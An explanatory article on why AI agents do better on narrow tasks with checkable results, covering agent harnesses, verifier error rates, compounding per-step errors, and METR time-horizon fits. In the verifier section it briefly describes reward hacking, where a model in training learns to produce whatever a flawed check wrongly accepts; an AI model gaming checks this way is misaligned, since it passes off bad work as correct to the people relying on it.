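# Why AI agents do better on narrow tasks whose results can be checked

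## What are scoped and open-ended agents, and what is verifiable feedback?

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by letting a language model choose actions, carrying them out, and feeding the results back to the model. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent connects it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's customer records, so that its output can have effects beyond that text. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and companies use them to answer customers, look things up and operate other programs. Since at least 2024, people who build agents have reported that they do well on narrow jobs whose results a machine can check, and less well on broad goals that nobody can score precisely. Whether and why this is true depends a good deal on what counts as narrow and what counts as a check.

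### A model in a loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software combines the user's request and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, and when it gets too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version.

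An early mistake stays in the files and in the prompt, and later steps build on it. But the agent also sees the result of every action, which gives it a chance to correct itself.

Everything around the model goes by the name of the harness. *Agent = model + harness* is the formula in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four parts that a harness must have: the loop, the tools, some management of what goes into the prompt, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a spending limit or a check that ordinary code performs. Without that control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. (An *evaluation* harness is something else: software that puts an agent through test tasks and grades it.)

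An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, and the harness can matter a lot. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though with only 50 tasks, that is the difference between one success and six.

A step is one action and its result, such as a search, an edit to a file or an email. An attempt is one complete run at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires. *Time horizon* instead measures the agent. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the agent completes at some fixed rate, usually 50%. The survey also defines a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion of completion.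 This is stricter than everyday usage, because people give agents plenty of work that has no such criterion.

### Two tasks

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a website that lets people log in with an empty password field. The code is in a repository, a project folder with a record of every change, and comes with tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check whether it does what it should. To fix the bug, an agent searches for the login code, reads it, changes a condition, and runs the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and those that passed before still do.

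Most errors in this task show up within seconds or minutes, at the next test run, and anyone can see them because the test program prints the failure. Tests can miss some errors, though. For example, the agent might fix the security hole on the login page but leave the same hole in the mobile app, which no test covers. That error stays hidden until a reviewer reads the change or an intruder finds the hole.

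Now suppose the owner of a small business tells an agent to "improve our marketing". The example comes from *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (Voloshin, 2026), an opinion piece that argues against giving agents such orders. Voloshin heads a firm that sells AI integration, so he has a commercial interest in that argument. The agent might read the customer list, draft a newsletter, raise the bid on an advertisement or write to a shop. Each step returns a result, such as confirmation that the newsletter went out or that the bid is now higher, but none of these results shows whether the marketing improved. Sales figures might, some weeks later, but sales also change with the season and competitors' actions, so the owner may never find out which steps helped.

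Voloshin imagines a jeweler whose agent, told to "increase visibility", promises large retailers more pieces than the workshop can make. Every email goes through without an error message. The mistake becomes apparent when the orders are due, too late to undo it.

### What "scoped" bundles together

A scoped agent has a defined kind of task, a fixed set of actions and a stated condition for success. The login repair is a typical job for one. The marketing order needs an open-ended agent, which has a broad goal, many possible actions and no complete test of success.

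A scoped agent still chooses its own steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes *workflows*, in which programmers set the sequence and models complete individual steps, from *agents*, in which the model decides what to do next. A workflow might have a model write an outline, run a check on the outline, then have the model write the document. Programmers can't plan a bug repair this way because they don't know beforehand which files need changing.

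Many real products mix the two. *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) describes a bot that releases new software at the company HumanLayer. Ordinary code puts the new version on a trial site and runs the tests. An agent then takes over and proposes releasing the part of the site that customers see. A person refuses and asks for the server side first, so the agent changes the order. After the person approves, ordinary code runs the tests again and can trigger a rollback if they fail. The agent chooses its own steps, but only from a small set, and the whole job takes five to ten steps.

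That bot has nearly everything people mean by "scoped", and this makes it easy to miss that the word covers at least five properties. The goal is precise. The permitted actions are few. The setting is familiar. A check is cheap. And someone can undo the damage. Other tasks have some of these without the rest:

| Task | Precise goal? | Few kinds of action? | Familiar setting? | Cheap check? | Reversible? |
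|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a bug in well-tested code | Mostly | No | Often | Yes | Yes, until release |
| Prove a new theorem in a proof checker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer an upset customer by email | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Release tested software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a rollback plan |
| "Improve our marketing" | No | No | No | No | Seldom |

How narrow a task is doesn't determine whether a program can check the result. Proving a new theorem is not a narrow task and may take a very long argument, yet a program can check the finished proof. Writing a three-sentence email to a customer is about as narrow as office work gets, but no program can settle whether it was the right thing to write.

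Often only part of a job is verifiable. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists a well-handled refund among the things that are not verifiable, along with a good report and the right flight. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund, a program checks whether the payment went through and whether the ticket is closed, while a second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained itself. Both are right about refunds, since the payment can be checked but the handling can't, or at least not in the same way.

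In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay, Wei gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do (a sudoku), about equally hard to check and to do (adding two 900-digit numbers), and much harder to check than to do (inventing a diet takes a minute, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years). More usefully, Wei points out that work done beforehand can shift a task along this scale. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, and good tests let anyone judge a repair to the login page. Somebody had to write those tests, though, and people rarely count that work when they compare coding agents with marketing agents.

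### Verifiers, from strong to weak

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a result. Its feedback counts as verifiable when it is fast, cheap, repeatable and mostly correct. Verifiers make two kinds of mistake, and it helps to have names for them before ranking anything. A false acceptance passes a wrong result; the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong results that get through. A false rejection fails a right one. In symbols,

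*f* = P(accept | wrong), and the false rejection rate = P(reject | right).

The strongest verifier is a **proof checker** such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not match the problem its writer had in mind. A **compiler**, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run, is nearly as strict but checks far less. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but a login page that admits everybody can still compile.

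**Tests** check what a program does, but only on the inputs someone thought to try, so they tend to accept some incorrect programs. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, the original tests for a set of short programming exercises accepted 15.3% of the solutions that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those solutions were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected some correct solutions.

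**Comparison with a known answer** mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. A checker that matches text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". On mathematics questions, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject around half of the correct answers.

The **model judge** ranks below these. It is a language model that scores a result, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Model judges are least needed in mathematics, and outside it the right verdict may itself be debatable. In one case, a rubric required an agent to read a file before editing it,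 and a judge passed an agent that hadn't done so. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) counts this as an error, but one could reasonably agree with the judge because the agent had just created the file.

**Human review** ranks next because it is expensive and slow. Anthropic calls it the gold standard and recommends using it to calibrate model judges, but an agent that makes hundreds of attempts can't wait for a person to read each one. The **delayed real-world outcome**, such as whether sales rose or the customer stayed, ranks last. It is closest to what the owner wanted, but it is slow, it happens once, and other causes also affect it. This order reflects how useful each signal is as feedback. Ranking the signals by relevance would almost reverse it, since a compiler's result, for example, is exact but hardly anyone cares about it for its own sake.

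Reading *f* alone can mislead, since a verifier that rejects everything has an *f* of zero. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran those programs on solutions the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the valid ones. Most of the false rejections the researchers traced came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, for instance, the checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

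Checks that people rely on can also pass bad work. Yin and colleagues audited the benchmarks they drew on and removed 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work, because the program that read its results counted skipped tests as passes. False rejections waste good work, but false acceptances are usually worse, because bad work goes out marked as correct and a model in training can learn to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts (reward hacking).

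### The thesis as builders put it in 2025

In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared an agent's mistakes to compound interest, saying that a 1% error rate compounds over a plan of 5,000 steps (Fortune, 2025). In April Dex wrote that most builders he had talked to gave up on the plain loop after finding that anything beyond 10 to 20 turns became a mess. In July the engineer Utkarsh Kanwat, who had built more than a dozen such systems, argued that the agents that work are "smart, bounded tools that do one thing well" (Jacobs, *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*).

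AI agents tend to fail at broad goals because small errors pile up over many steps. They tend to succeed when the task is narrow and has an automatic check, because the check catches errors, gives developers something to train the model on, and makes the cost of a finished result predictable.

This view combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Kanwat's main claim is about errors. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. He proposed cutting work into three to five steps, each with its own check, a way to roll back and a person to confirm. He called the problem "mathematical reality" and denied that it was about model capability. That denial is the boldest part of his claim, since part of being more capable is making fewer errors per step.

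Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and have a program score each one. Neither account requires the task to be short. If Wei and Karpathy are right, models should learn through training to write long proofs sooner than short, tactful emails.

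The claim about **cost** got the least attention. Kanwat built an agent that answered questions about a database in conversation. Each new turn required processing the whole conversation again, so 100 turns cost $50 to $100. His tool for writing single functions avoided this problem because it kept no history. In 2024, Anthropic noticed a commercial version of the same idea. Several companies were already charging for customer-support agents by the successful resolution rather than by the hour or the word. This pricing requires the buyer and seller to agree on what counts as a resolution.

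## How quickly do small errors per step ruin a long task?

Kanwat's figure of 36% comes from multiplying 0.95 by itself 20 times. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps of a task with probability

*q* = *p*ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. It falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
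|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is dependable over ten steps, but over 100 steps it fails almost two times out of three. Over the 5,000 steps in Hassabis's example, it has practically no chance of success. To finish a plan that long even half the time, an agent would have to average no more than about one mistake in 7,200 steps.

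The formula also works in reverse. To find how long a task an agent can finish at some chosen success rate *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 13 steps. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9%, on one of about 693. If the agent has to succeed 95% of the time, even 99.9% accuracy per step limits it to tasks of about 51 steps.

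When *p* is close to 1, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length, so small gains in accuracy matter much more once accuracy is high. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step to the length, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps. On a test made of single steps, both are gains of one percentage point.

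Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that AI progress can seem to be running out when judged by accuracy alone, even while the tasks a model can finish keep getting longer at the same pace. If the length of those tasks keeps doubling, starting from a single step, the accuracy required per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%.

### What the formula assumes

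Multiplying like this is reliable only if all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, the agent never recovers from an error, and the task needs every step. Each of these assumptions can be false for an agent, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low depending on which ones are.

An agent whose accuracy varies from step to step always finishes a task less often than one with the same average accuracy on every step. For example, an agent that always gets 19 steps of a 20-step job right and always gets the other one wrong has an average accuracy of 95%, but it never finishes the job. Errors that cluster in the same attempts have the opposite effect. If an agent misreads the bug report in 5% of its attempts and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise gets every step right, its average accuracy is also 95%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts, whether they take 20 steps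 or 2,000.

Many steps are also optional. An agent repairing the login page may open the wrong file, see that it has nothing to do with passwords, and open another, losing only a few seconds.

The ability to recover from errors probably matters most. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. He proposes a model in which a system is either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back at each step. Suppose an agent that is on track goes off at 5% of steps, and one that is off track gets back at half of them. The agent will be on track at the end about 91% of the time, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. The original formula gives 36% for 20 steps and practically zero for 2,000. To recover, though, the agent has to find out that it's off track, which is a lot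 easier with a proof checker or a failing test. Miranda suggests fitting both models to data on how success falls with task length, to see which fits better.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

Researchers worried about accumulating errors well before language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked on programs that learn to play a racing game and Mario Bros. from screen images and the expert's actions.

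A good driver stays on the road, so the recordings mostly show the road from the middle. When the learner drifts towards the edge, it sees things the recordings hardly cover and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and a run lasts *T* steps. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, making up to *T* mistakes. Adding this up over all *T* steps gives at most *T*²ε mistakes on average, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound. With ε at 0.1% and a run of 100 steps, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes per run, while the bound is ten.

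This measure differs from *p*ⁿ, which is the chance of a run with no mistakes and ignores everything after the first one. In a racing game, the result depends mostly on what happens after the first mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts by training a learner on the expert's recordings as usual. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation the learner encounters with the right action. DAgger adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new learner on all of them, and repeats. After some rounds, the training data include situations at the edge of the road and the actions that recover from them.

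With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as *uTε*, where *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But if a single mistake can spoil the rest of the run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. An expert can quickly steer a car back from the grass, but may not be able to undo the damage once Voloshin's jeweler has promised more pieces than the workshop can make.

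Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that errors need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without DAgger. They analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models and penalises a model more the lower the probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The learner's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one set of rules throughout, and those rules can express what the expert does. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with longer runs when measured as a share of the total reward available.

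The condition about richness matters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors do grow with length when a model cannot fully represent what it imitates. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each word or action has this problem to some degree. They point out that a language model of limited size may be unable to fully represent what it imitates, since it has to imitate text from the whole internet.

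### LeCun's argument about text

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the formula to language models on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Autoregressive* means that the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. If every token has a chance *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Better training can lower *e*, but the probability still falls as the answer gets longer. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, when he called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign" in slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

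In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun acknowledged the weak point in his argument, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

With a 1% error rate per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 tries. Language models already wrote sensible answers of that length when LeCun made the slide, so either fatal errors are far rarer than 1% per token or most slips do no harm. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most slips do no harm. It cites measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context, and it treats those tokens as the places where an answer can go seriously wrong. If only 90 of the 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk, the answer would be right about 40% of the time.

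That is still exponential decay, only slower. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, because even a long argument rests on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

The main reply to LeCun is that a model can correct itself. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong result and correct it before answering. The chance of error then rises and falls again as the text gets longer, whereas in LeCun's formula it only rises.

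Another commenter answered with the racing-car problem. Long outputs take a model into situations that its training text doesn't cover, and it may not have learned how to recover. This commenter predicted that models would have the most trouble in fields where people do their thinking in private. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so models learn to carry on after a slip. Scientific papers hardly ever show their authors' false starts, so models learn much less from them about recovering from a wrong idea. By the end of the exchange, this commenter was less convinced that language models were doomed.

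Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that software around a model could check for errors, go back and try something else. They are more worried about a model that never learned the right step. In their test puzzle, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. During training, it sees the correct path up to the point it has to predict. It can therefore learn to look up the next point on a path without ever learning to choose the right path at the start, which is the only hard decision in the puzzle. Both kinds of network they tested failed this way. Raising the average per-step accuracy to the power of *n* would describe these failures badly, because nearly all the risk is in one step.

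### Testing execution on its own

When a model fails at a long task, it may have planned badly, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the last possibility, because it gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of words from the list, given one or more per turn (one message to the model and its reply). In each turn the model looks up the words' numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57.

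The researchers first gave models one word per turn and made them answer without writing out any reasoning. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion, running each model 100 times. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

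Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. This is a bit surprising, since the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model helped only slightly. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the trouble came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

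### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. This may have been because the model's input was getting longer, because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes, or both.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

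Size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is a probable continuation. If so, *p* depends on earlier errors, and the assumption of independence is too optimistic.

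Qwen3 avoided this effect when it used a mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations: this kind of training rewards success at the task more than a plausible continuation, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Asking Gemma3 to think step by step did not remove the effect, but that test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns.

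When told to recheck its previous total at every turn, Gemma3 did better at first but then ran out of room for text, and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode often made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this is possible because the last total contains everything the model needs, which is true of few real tasks.

### How far reasoning carries a model

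In another experiment, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried got past six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them. If *p*ⁿ held exactly, Claude 4 Sonnet would have made about one mistake in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800, which means 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per step. Hardly any test of single steps would detect that difference, but it would be enough for GPT-5 to handle a list about five times as long.

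These numbers come from only 20 to 50 runs per model. In principle, a model can add the numbers in a list all at once, so the task may not be a true sequence of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and saw a similar pattern.

They also note that doing well on the running total is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient, because real agents choose among many actions, and more than one plan may be correct. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. Roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) looked like self-conditioning. This is suggestive at best, since an agent may repeat a failed search only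 because it has found no alternative.

The most important limit is that their measure of success doesn't count self-correction. A run fails at its first wrong total, even if the model repairs it on the next turn. The model also gets no feedback when a total is wrong. An agent fixing the login page gets feedback each time it runs the tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long that agent would last. Sinha and colleagues expect self-correction to help where mistakes are easy to undo.

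In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and had them make each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. This removes self-conditioning, because the model can't see earlier mistakes to copy, but it also prevents the model from noticing them. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, but not with more. It almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Taking a vote among repeated answers didn't correct those moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

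o4-mini did better when it had to write out the next eight moves before committing to one, because a bad move often led to a contradiction soon after. When several of these overlapping forecasts were combined, it reached 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. Other models failed on mostly different moves, so which steps are hard seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

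## Do real agents fail the way the arithmetic predicts?

To apply the formula to a real task, we need to know how many steps the task takes, and that number is rarely fixed. One agent may repair the login page in eight tool calls and another in eighty. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, publishes the best-known data of this kind on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new models come out.

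### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none. The suite has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. An agent tries each task about six times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

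*q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the curve gives exactly one half when *t* equals *h*, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it runs, since agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

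### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. It rests on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If that chance is the same for every minute of human work, then

*q*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is a half-life, like a radioactive atom's, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

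People fit the pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would put their success rate at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

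In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

*q*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ)

The scale λ is larger for better agents. The hazard rate stays constant if the shape *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, as with a machine that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded because every model's *k* was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve always improves its fit.

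Many of the models had a *k* of about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard rate falls by roughly a quarter each time the distance into the task doubles. The table shows what this does to agents with the same 50% horizon:

| Shape | Success at a tenth of the horizon | At twice the horizon | At eight times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.4% |
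| *k* = 0.6 (many AI models) | 84% | 35% | 9% |
| *k* = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 22% |

A lower *k* raises success rates on very long tasks but lowers them on short ones. As models improved, *k* hardly changed. Almost all the progress came from changes in λ, which lower the hazard rate by the same proportion at every point in a task. Better models therefore fail less often per minute of work, which is evidence against Kanwat's view that capability is not the issue.

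### How little is known about high reliability

Many jobs need much more than 50% reliability, and the choice of curve matters a great deal for them. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably, would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes with a constant hazard rate, about 50 seconds with *k* at 0.6, and 0.6 seconds with the human value of 0.37. The last figure is absurd for anyone who can do a 16-hour task half the time, which is a good reason not to take any of these extrapolations literally.

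The data don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Ord says the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. METR tested a range of curves by fitting each one to all but one family of similar tasks, then predicting the results for that family. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly noise.

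A few failures on easy tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Ord's original rule would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the model's was about 70 minutes. METR then altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Removing the easy failures had made the fitted curve steeper at both ends.

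Those easy failures can leave an agent without a 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of even the shortest tasks, there is no task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

Even the 50% horizons are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between two people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The problem persists with newer models, whose abilities are "getting harder to measure", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving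 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Length or difficulty?

Ord's model treats a long task as a long series of chances to fail. Jacob Hilton proposes in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* that long tasks might instead be harder because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. In his toy model, the task draws some random numbers and the agent draws some too, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number of all. If the task's share of draws grows in proportion to its length, the chance of success is

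*q*(*t*) = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

This is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. The fitted values of β for 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, as you would expect if the task lengths were noisy.

Cutting a job into short pieces with a check after each one, as Kanwat recommends, should help a lot if failures come from the number of steps, but if they come from one hard part, as in Hilton's account, the piece that contains it will still fail. The failures of o4-mini at Checkers Jumping look more like Hilton's account, because they were concentrated in a few moves. Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail at easier parts, and expects the truth to combine the two accounts. In a reply to the post, Ord suggested a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and said he had always expected something to beat his own model.

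The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so a curve with one smooth shape throughout doesn't capture the pattern. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

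### Do agents get safer as they go?

METR's data record whether each attempt passed, not when it went wrong, and the "hazard rate" comes from comparing different tasks of different lengths. A falling hazard rate therefore doesn't directly show that agents make fewer mistakes as a task goes on. They might, because an agent that has worked for an hour without failing may understand the problem by then.

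A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 74.5%. Raising that to the fourth power predicts a 31% success rate on four-hour tasks, but the actual average is 51%, because the agent finishes 96% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones.

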